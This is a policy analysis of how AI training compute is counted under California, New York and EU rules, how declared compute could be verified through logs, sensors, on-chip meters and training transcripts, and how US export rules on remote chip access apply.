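California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

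New York amended its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, to match California's. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original also covered models produced by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this provision, along with a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million.

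Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations to further train another company's model, which was originally trained with 10^26. The result may well be a "frontier model", because the count includes the original run. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The most natural reading is that the company doing the further training isn't a frontier developer, because it used only 10^24 operations itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only host others' models or build applications on them aren't frontier developers either.

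California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Under the version that the California Assembly analyzed, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. The EU's one-third test sets almost the same threshold when the original model was trained with 10^26 operations, but a threshold ten times higher when it was trained with 10^27.

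Neither state's definition of a frontier model deals with most of the harder cases. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader count than the Commission's, to make the figure harder to manipulate.

| Computation | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run and fine-tuning | Count | Count | Count |
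| Private artificial data, including discarded samples | Counts | No explicit rule | Counts |
| Public artificial data | Doesn't count | No explicit rule | Counts only if the developer recently released it |
| Training a private teacher model | Doesn't count | No explicit rule | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Don't count | No explicit rule | Discarded branches count, basic research is a gray area |
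| Safety testing | Doesn't count | No explicit rule | Doesn't count if it only reduces risk |

### One base model and two derivatives

Suppose company A trains a base model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and lets others build on it. Company B fine-tunes a copy to answer legal questions, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Company C trains another copy on scientific papers, using 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table gives the figures in units of 10^24 FLOP.

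| Model | Each operation once | Cumulative for each model |
|---|---|---|
| A's base model | 40 | 40 |
| B's legal model | 2 | 42 |
| C's science model | 15 | 55 |
| Total | 57 | 137 |

Counting each operation once gives a total of 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This is the work the chips did, so a regulator can compare it with the chips' capacity, the power they used or a national cap on computation.

The cumulative total is 1.37 × 10^26 because it includes A's run three times. It is the compute the three companies would have needed if each had started from nothing. The individual cumulative figures are more useful than their sum because a regulator applying a threshold needs to know how much compute went into each model. All three models exceed 10^25 and none exceeds 10^26, although the sum does.

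More generally, if a training run used *f* FLOP and *n* models contain its results, the cumulative total counts the run *n* times, as *n* × *f* FLOP. If 100 companies fine-tuned A's model, A's one training run would add about 4 × 10^27 FLOP to the total. All 101 certificates could be correct, much as the smelters in Iceland and the buyers abroad could each defend their claims to the same electricity.

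Under the one-third test, C becomes a provider because it added 37.5 percent, while B, which added only 5 percent, does not. A regulator who assigned each model's entire compute to its provider would credit C with 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, most of which A paid for.

A registry could avoid this by giving each training run its own entry, naming the company that ordered it and the data center that carried it out. A model's certificate would then list the runs that went into it. Adding up every run in the registry gives the physical total, and adding up the runs on a model's certificate gives the cumulative figure for that model. Casper and colleagues recommend something close to this, an itemized report that describes each activity and explains every estimate and exemption.

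Cloud companies' records would limit the claims. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total computation is an upper bound on the computation used by any single job it ran. If C rented enough chips for 10^25 FLOP, it can't have done a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on them.

The one-third test can also leave no one responsible for a model. Suppose A had used only 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train its model, and B had added 2 × 10^24. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold, but A's own model is below the threshold and B added only 22 percent of A's compute. By the Commission's numerical tests, neither company would have the extra duties. The Commission could still step in if it learned that the model existed, because it calls the one-third test only "indicative" and can designate a model individually.

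### Teachers and the data they write

With distillation, the training compute attributed to a model depends almost entirely on the rule for what counts. Suppose a developer has a private teacher model with the same training compute and number of parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. The developer uses it to generate 2 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 10-billion-parameter student model on that text.

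- Training the student takes 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The EU's cumulative count includes the computation used to train the student and to generate the text it was trained on, a total of about 1.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Generating the text took thirteen times as much computation as training on it. If the developer had generated ten times as much text and kept the best tenth, the rejected text would also count, and the total would be more than 1.6 × 10^25.

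If the developer publishes the text, the compute used to generate it no longer counts, and the figure falls to 1.2 × 10^23. The Commission excludes this compute because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That makes sense for text collected from the internet, but a developer knows which text its own model wrote. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out free public resources unless the developers themselves released them recently, for example in the previous six months.

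Counting the teacher's training would raise the student's figure to about 4 × 10^25. The Commission's draft guidelines counted it, as Casper and colleagues note, but the final version does not. Casper and colleagues consider distillation one of the most important loopholes and give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from a stronger DeepSeek model, R1. V3's widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the cost of training R1.

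The Commission's final rule has some merit. If ten students learn from the same teacher, counting the teacher in full for each student adds its training compute to the total ten times. A student's developer may also not know how much compute was used to train a competitor's teacher. But the student's certificate should at least name the teacher, since a reader who sees only 1.7 × 10^24 would have no reason to expect that the student learned from a model trained with more than twenty times as much compute.

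When the student's developer buys the text from another company, both companies record the same work. The seller logs it as answering a customer's questions, and the buyer logs it as making training data. To count the operations only once, the work should be entered in the ledger under the seller, whose chips did it, and linked to the student. This won't work if the buyer hides its purpose, which is a problem for account tracking to address.

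### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores these attempts, called rollouts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Generating a rollout involves the same calculations as answering a customer, so someone who sees only the type of calculation would classify it as inference, the ordinary use of a finished model.

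Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 10 million problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Generating the attempts takes about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the model on a quarter of them takes slightly less than 10^24 FLOP. A count that left out generating the attempts would miss more than half of the compute.

California and New York name reinforcement learning, so the rollouts should count there. The EU guidelines don't mention rollouts, but their general rule covers them, since the model wouldn't have improved without them. The guidelines exclude the training of a reward model, a separate model that scores the rollouts, but don't specify whether the computation spent on scoring counts.

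Rollouts also complicate the hardware formula. The model writes one token at a time, and the chip spends much of the time waiting for data from memory, so its utilization is often far lower than during ordinary training. An auditor who assumed 40 percent utilization for all the chip-hours would overstate the compute. She needs separate hours and utilization figures for rollouts and training, especially if the same chips serve customers in between.

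Some computation has two purposes, as when a company answers a customer's question and later trains a model on the answer. The guidelines' wording on private artificial data could cover that answer, but counting every saved conversation would make much of the compute used in a company's ordinary business count as training compute. A certificate could report such data separately until the Commission decides whether to count it.

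### Discarded runs and joint projects

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, makes five copies, and trains each copy differently with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It keeps the best copy and deletes the others. The training that produced the surviving model used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the whole project used 1.4 × 10^25. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two figures.

The guidelines exclude failed experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learned from them. If a developer generates 100 samples of artificial data and keeps the best ten, the guidelines count all 100, because the developer had to generate them all to find those ten. Keeping the best of five copies of a model seems closer to the second case, but the guidelines don't address it. Casper and colleagues would count the deleted copies, since a developer could otherwise leave out much of its work by labeling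 it as discarded. A limit on total computation would count all discarded work, because the chips ran the computation whether or not anyone kept the result.

Joint projects create the opposite risk, that each partner reports only its own share. If two companies each contribute 6 × 10^24 FLOP to one model, neither contribution reaches 10^25, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission would usually treat a consortium's coordinator, or sometimes the consortium itself, as the provider. New York's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", which should stop partners from dividing a run to stay under the threshold. Casper and colleagues likewise treat formal partners as a single developer.

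The registry should have a single entry for the run and list each partner's share under it. Adding up separate reports from the partners and their cloud company could count the same physical compute more than once.

### What the figure says about the model

Training compute is an increasingly rough guide to what a model can do. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* argues that an efficient model below the EU compute threshold could have more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above it. Distillation makes compute an even less reliable guide, because a student model benefits from its teacher's computation, which the student's own compute figure may leave out. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities.

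*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using training compute as a measure because outside parties can ideally verify it, and because it rises with cost, so a high threshold mostly affects well-funded developers. The paper puts the compute for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25, and notes that these costs fall over time. These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models to examine first, but they don't make it a measure of danger.

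A certificate can therefore state that C's model has 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, to within 30 percent, under the EU guidelines of July 2025, and that C added 1.5 × 10^25 of it. It can't certify that a model with a lower figure is less capable or safer. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

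## Verifying declared training compute

The 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP on company C's certificate is based on figures that A and C reported about themselves. Regulators mostly have to accept such figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none included an independent technical way to check a developer's figures.

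A verifier could check declared training compute in several ways, from reading a cloud company's logs to repeating part of the training. The stronger checks require more access to the developer's secrets, and most also require hardware that nobody has built yet.

### Logs and a registry of workloads

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer had, and for how long, to bill customers. Avellar proposes that the companies use the hardware formula to calculate each customer's FLOP and report the totals twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor. Because a customer can divide its work among several cloud companies, the companies would also need a way to share their figures.

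A cloud bill is fairly good evidence of the chip-hours used when the developer and the cloud company are unrelated, because the developer won't pay for hours it didn't use and the cloud company won't give hours away. A developer that owns its data center has no such bill. Even a complete log of chip-hours mainly gives an upper limit on training compute, which for 1 million H100-hours is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision.

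*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more demanding method called "compute accounting". A data center operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier checks the entries. The operator then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

An entry could be limited to the start and end times, the number of chips, the kind of work, and a hash of the code and data. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash. The operator therefore commits to one version of the facts when it submits the entry, but shows the files only if the verifier asks for them later.

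### Readings from outside the chip

Sensors can help a verifier judge whether an entry describes the work correctly. Ansari cites a classifier that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of models, using readings such as power use and network traffic. Nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on operators trying to disguise their work.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers used a coil to measure a GPU's electric current for 23.4 hours. They fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, so that anything unlike it would raise an alarm. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that the researchers had disguised in five ways. When used as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among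 inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor also raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip raised false alarms that often, a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 a day. The method also depends on the operator running only permitted work while it is being recorded. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training while showing no sign of a fault.

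*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all data entering or leaving a data center. If the verifier asked, the operator would have to show that its declared workloads match the recorded traffic. A complete match would be evidence that the cluster did no undeclared work, but it wouldn't reveal anything about clusters elsewhere.

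### Signed readings and double counting

A meter inside the chip could count the operations directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a meter that records clock cycles or some other measure of activity, ideally inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip then signs the readings, and the verifier checks the signature as in attestation.

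According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory use and traffic between chips. But they are meant for debugging, and the chip's firmware gives access to them, so they offer little protection against a determined cheat. Two other designs would be harder to tamper with. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down with use. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The other, FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), puts a second processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor all instructions and data going in and out.

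FlexHEG's designers intend its count to prevent double counting. Ansari doesn't describe the bookkeeping, but a counter that can only go up would make it fairly simple. If a chip's counter reads 6.8 × 10^20 when a training run begins and 1.02 × 10^21 when it ends ten days later, the registry credits the run with the 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP in between and rejects any attempt to count the same stretch toward another run. If the cloud company and its customer both report the work, both reports refer to that stretch, so the registry can merge them. Whether a base model's compute also counts toward the models that other companies build on it depends on the counting rules, not on the counter.

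A developer can understate its compute by withholding some readings, even if every signature is genuine. If it trained a model on 10,000 chips but handed in readings from only 8,000, its declared total would be a fifth too low. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want evidence of which chips were connected during the run. One option is for the chips to encrypt their traffic to each other, so that only chips with the right keys can take part. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether the chips, the network switches or the cluster's management software should enforce this.

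### Shavit's snapshots

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a scheme that doesn't need a running count from every chip. It relies on traces that training leaves in the chips' memory, and on random inspections:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy, or snapshot, contains only part of it. The moments have to be random because a cheating developer could otherwise swap in false weights just before each snapshot.
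2. The firmware calculates a hash of the snapshot and keeps it on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript for each run. It contains the training data in order, the settings (including the random numbers used), and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved along the way. At first the verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
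4. The verifier picks chips at random from a directory of chip owners. An inspector checks each chip's serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
5. The developer has to show that each snapshot came from a run it declared. If it can't, or if the declared run broke the rules, the verifier has caught it.

Physical inspection is necessary because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections. Most attacks on these protections damage the chip in ways an inspector could find. Developers that don't want inspectors in their buildings could send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site.

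The number of chips to inspect follows from the same reasoning as the number of servers to check in a warehouse, with an allowance for chips that took part in a run but saved no snapshot. Let *K* be the size of run the verifier wants to catch, in FLOP, and *a* the FLOP one chip can do in a day. The owner has *N* chips, each saves *f* snapshots a day on average, the run lasts *T* days, and inspections take place every *m* days. The chance that a randomly chosen chip contains evidence is

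*q* = *K* / (*a* × *T* × *N*) × (1 − e^(−*f* × *m*))

The first part is the smallest share of the owner's chips that could have done the run in *T* days. The second is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot in *m* days. To catch the run with probability *p*, the verifier has to inspect

*s* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) × *m* / *T*

chips in each round.

In one of Shavit's cases, the owner has 100,000 H100s and the verifier wants a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Each chip does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day and saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The run lasts a year, with inspections every 30 days. The run needs at least 314 chips, or 0.31 percent of the total, and 95 percent of those would save a snapshot between inspections. So *q*, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run, is about 0.3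 percent, and *s*, the number of chips checked at each inspection, is about 63. The verifier inspects 771 chips a year, less than 1 percent of the total.

This assumes the chips run at peak speed, which favors the developer because it then needs the fewest chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, the developer would need 785 chips, and the verifier could catch it with about 308 inspections a year.

The formula's guarantee is also limited to runs that reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A snapshot from the first 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't prove that a run reached 10^25, because the developer might have stopped there. To get the same guarantee for runs of 10^25 FLOP, a verifier has to halve *K*, which roughly doubles the inspections to about 1,500 a year.

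Small runs are much harder to catch. For the same 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP takes 60 inspections a year, but catching one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP), takes more than 24,000. The number of inspections also grows in proportion to the number of chips. To find a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

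### Rerunning part of a transcript

The scheme works only if the verifier can tell a true transcript from a false one. Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original. Shavit builds on an earlier protocol called proof-of-learning, in which the verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints. She starts from the first, trains on the data listed for that segment, and compares the result with the second.

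Rerunning training does not exactly reproduce the original weights, because chips round their results and small differences in the order of additions change the rounding. These differences grow as training goes on, so the verifier reruns only short segments and allows a margin of error. Suppose the weights moved a distance of 10 between two checkpoints, and the rerun ended 0.2 away from the second one. The error is 2 percent, which would pass if the margin were 5 percent. The margin has to be wide enough for honest developers to pass but narrow enough to catch forged checkpoints.

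Reruns can also take a lot of compute. If a developer forged 100 of a transcript's 1,000 segments, the verifier would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one by rerunning 22. If the developer forged only ten, the verifier would have to rerun about 206 for the same chance, which would take about a fifth of the compute used in the original training.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a cheaper test that a verifier can apply to every segment. They call the general problem proof-of-training-data. Their test relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For each text they calculate

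memorization = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. They tried this on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, and on the Pythia models, a family of language models in several sizes. On average, memorization of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment and then gradually faded. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. In a forged checkpoint, the peak should be missing or in the wrong place.

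The test can also put an upper limit on how much of the declared data a developer skipped. The verifier measures how much memorization of each text rises from one checkpoint to the next, and finds the value that 10 percent of unseen texts fall below. If the developer skipped the whole segment of data declared between those checkpoints, about 10 percent of the segment's texts should fall below that value too. If only 3 percent do, the developer skipped at most about three-tenths of the segment. A small sample of the texts is enough for this estimate.

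Choi and colleagues report that their methods detected all the published attacks on proof-of-learning and can add as little as 1.3 percent to the original run's compute. But they call the methods "not provably robust", and nobody has ruled out an attack that would defeat them. Any check that uses so little compute will also almost certainly miss a change to only a few texts, though such a small change would hardly affect the FLOP figure.

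A more serious problem for a compute threshold is that the memorization test is meant to detect declared data that the developer didn't use, while a developer trying to stay under the threshold has a reason to train on more data than it declares. Rerunning a segment of the training should expose this, because the extra training would have produced different weights from those in the rerun.

The transcript must also start at the beginning of training, or a developer could present one long run as several short ones. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce from a short number. The developer would also commit to its settings and data before training, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. Committing to the data in advance is difficult for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from rollouts generated during training.

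Once the verifier accepts a transcript, she can calculate the FLOP herself as 6 × *P* × *D*, because the transcript shows the number of parameters (*P*) and training tokens (*D*).

### Secrets and older chips

A transcript contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer trusts the verifier with its data and weights, and they leave confidentiality to later work. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer loads the transcript onto the cluster, which checks it against the hashes filed earlier and reruns the chosen segments. The verifier learns only whether the transcript passed.

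Two rival governments would have to agree that neither had tampered with the cluster, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cryptographic methods could in principle prove that a developer did the training correctly without revealing the data, but Shavit considers them far too slow for large models.

Shavit's firmware would also have to work on chips already in use. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and it may be impossible to add them. Even on new chips, the firmware can't easily distinguish a training run from a climate simulation, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only chips the owner allows the verifier to monitor.

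Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one version of FlexHEG, which they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years and then attach to existing chips. Ansari still rated FlexHEG as needing research in April 2026.

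### What exists and what is still a design

Ansari sorts mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products, and "near-term" mechanisms need only engineering work. Mechanisms labeled "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to construction.

| Mechanism | What exists | Ansari's rating |
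|---|---|---|
| Cloud logs and billing records | In daily use | Currently deployable |
| Recognizing workloads from sensor readings | Accurate with cooperative users | Currently deployable, or near-term against disguised work |
| On-chip metering | Debugging counters on the H100 | Requires R&D |
| Attesting a workload with a TEE | Works on single chips | Requires R&D |
| Proof-of-learning and training transcripts | Experiments on small models | Requires R&D |
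| FlexHEG | A design | Requires R&D |

These ratings come from published literature, and Ansari took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. The strict rating for transcripts seems justified, even though Choi and colleagues tested their methods on real models. Llama 3.1 405B is about 400 times as large as their 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and Ansari found no protocol that was both efficient and provably secure.

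Scher and Thiergart similarly believe that countries could verify many kinds of agreements even at short notice, given enough political will, but that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research first. In the meantime, physical access can often replace missing technology, for example by letting inspectors watch a data center directly. O'Gara and colleagues list open questions, such as how to extend TEEs to training runs on many chips at once, instead of grading each mechanism.

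In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that five include reports of compute use, four include cryptographic proof of training, and three include rerunning declared workloads.

### Training across several sites

A developer can split a training run across several data centers. Shavit's sampling still works if all the chips are on the list, because the verifier selects individual chips rather than data centers. If several owners might be contributing to one run, the verifier has to treat all their chips as one pool, which takes many more inspections. In the worked case, increasing the pool from 100,000 chips to 10 million raises the number of inspections from 771 to about 77,000 a year.

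Chips that aren't on the list are a bigger problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates the hardware cost of training a model across many sites, each too small for any proposed registration rule to cover. The estimates are about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

Rahman calculates that the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site. A company would have no reason to accept this loss unless it had a strong reason to hide. A limit on FLOP would still have failed, though the harm might be smaller than from a well-planned run of 10^26 FLOP.

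The estimates also go well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman based the main efficiency assumptions on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters. Rahman considers the general finding robust but says the exact values are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Distributed training wastes computation, so a developer needs more chips in total, and a registry that covers most of the world's chips makes it hard to obtain them unnoticed. Older, unregistered chips would weaken the registry, because a developer could combine them with newer ones. Rahman therefore recommends adding inspections at short notice and rewards for whistleblowers, since a network of many sites needs more staff,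 any of whom could report it.

### At most X, exactly X, and nothing else

A verifier might want to certify that certain chips did at most *X* FLOP, that a particular training run used *X*, or that no other large run took place.

| Evidence | "These chips did at most *X*" | "This run used *X*" | "No other run took place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Yes, from chip-hours and peak speed | As an estimate | No |
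| Signed readings | Yes, more precisely | Yes, if every chip in the run reports | No |
| Accepted transcript | No | Yes | No |
| Random snapshots | No | Only with the transcript | Probably, above a set size and on monitored chips |
| Registry with verified entries | Yes | As an estimate | Yes, if too few chip-hours remain at the listed sites |

The last entry depends on subtraction. Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the verifier has confirmed how 20.5 million of those chip-hours were used. In the remaining 1.1 million, the chips could have done at most 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP on 16-bit numbers, or 7.8 × 10^24 on 8-bit numbers. The verifier can therefore rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP at that site in those 90 days.

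The margin is small. If a tenth of the confirmed hours were actually spent on something else, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work even on 16-bit numbers. If the same number of hours went unexplained every quarter for a year, the limit on hidden work would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier could no longer rule out a run that continued from one quarter to the next.

She also has to know about every site. Koopmanschap and Barten think known data centers are the easier part of the problem, since the authorities can cut the power if monitoring leaves them in doubt. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computation. Epoch AI has located the buildings housing about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies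 that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, many times the roughly 30,000 H100s needed for a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP.

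## Tracking who uses the chips and the models

A registry can correctly record a chip's owner, site and serial number without identifying the company that uses it. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a simple case in which an American chip sits lawfully in a foreign data center and never moves, while a customer in a restricted country logs in and rents its computing power. A signed reply from the chip would confirm its identity, a network-delay check would confirm the country it is in, and an inspector would find no chips missing.

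Until recently, Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy advanced chips seemed free to rent them in other countries, according to National Law Review (2026). In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of these chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't state whether renting out time on them counted. Renting therefore appeared to avoid the risk of prison that smuggling carried.

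### The limit of 12 million TPP

A new rule, 15 CFR 744.24, took effect on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies, called "covered companies" below. BIS set the limit at 12 million aggregate TPP, the summed peak speed of the chips. Covered companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

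National Law Review worked out how much hardware exceeds the limit.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, which is small for a data center. By comparison, BIS told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

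At 40 percent of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 757 H100s could do about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A covered company could therefore stay under the limit and still train a substantial model, though it would need a year to get a result that a large American developer could get in days.

The limit applies to a single data center or a group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, and digital links are enough for sites to count as linked.

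But the rule measures what each data center supplies, and nobody adds up what one tenant rents across data centers. Suppose a Chinese company rents 757 H100s from each of 40 unconnected operators. It then has 30,280 chips, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over three months if it could train efficiently across all the sites. The company would have to connect the sites with its own software, which might make them count as linked data centers without any of the operators knowing. Only a record organized by tenant would reveal this, and no operator could keep one.

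The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States. A chip installed in Texas hasn't been exported, as National Law Review points out, so a covered company that rents it doesn't trigger the new license requirement. To learn how much American computing power Chinese companies use, officials would have to collect the domestic figures another way.

### Who the customer is, and whom it is working for

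To apply the limit, an operator has to find each tenant's ultimate parent. A company in Singapore whose parent is in Shanghai is covered, even if its staff, bank account and servers are all in Singapore. The operator also has to check the list of countries carefully, because National Law Review counts 22 embargoed countries, while Katten names 24, including Afghanistan, Iraq and Lebanon.

Suppliers have to check where a tenant is headquartered and whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls it. BIS says the ownership and control check is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. Suppose a Chinese fund owns 40 percent of a Singaporean startup and appoints most of its board. The startup's formal parent may be Singaporean, but Holland & Knight thinks BIS wants suppliers to consider control as well as ownership. A registry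 field that contained only the parent's address would not show the fund's control.

A data center can fall under the rule even if its tenant has no such owners. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets access "for" a covered company to include access by a tenant elsewhere that trains models for that company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. So if an Indian contractor rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Beijing, the contractor's ownership papers won't show that the rule applies. The operator also needs to know what the contractor is doing and who is paying.

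The limits of "providing models" are unclear. Suppose a French developer trains a model on 2,000 rented chips and later sells a Chinese firm access to it, using 20 chips to answer the firm's questions. Whether the data center needed a license depends on whether the relevant capacity is the 20 chips or all 2,000.

BIS exempts computing power that a data center supplies only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. WilmerHale notes that the exemption excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. The supplier must file a report naming the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. The same H100s can switch between ranking videos and training a language model, so the report's reliability depends on how well someone can tell the two uses apart. The methods for recognizing workloads from power readings or logs would help, but BIS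 asks the supplier for a description. Katten also found a discrepancy in the rule, whose introduction suggests that operators serving recommender systems will need a license after 90 days, despite the exemption.

### The older control and its 50 percent test

BIS also announced a broad reading of the 2023 control, which is still in force. BIS considers an export to be "for" a covered company if that company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or is the data center's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. As Holland & Knight quotes it, this test has no minimum size.

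The two tests catch different data centers. A data center with 200 H100s has an aggregate TPP of only 3.2 million, but the older control applies if a Chinese tenant uses 60 percent of its computing power. One with 10,000 H100s that reserves 2,000 of them for a Chinese tenant is well below the 50 percent threshold but far exceeds the new limit. Operators therefore have to track both the share and the amount of computing power that goes to each covered tenant.

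BIS maintains that the older control always had this meaning, and asks companies that broke it to come forward. That reading would make many rentals since 2023 unlawful after the fact. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about these past arrangements "significant but contestable". A tracking scheme would have difficulty checking these rentals, because few operators would have recorded a tenant's share of total computing power in 2024, when no one had told them it mattered.

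### What the seller has to find out

The rule puts much of the compliance work on chip sellers, who now have to know about their customers' customers as well. Under a note to the rule, a seller should obtain information about the data center's own know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to BIS.

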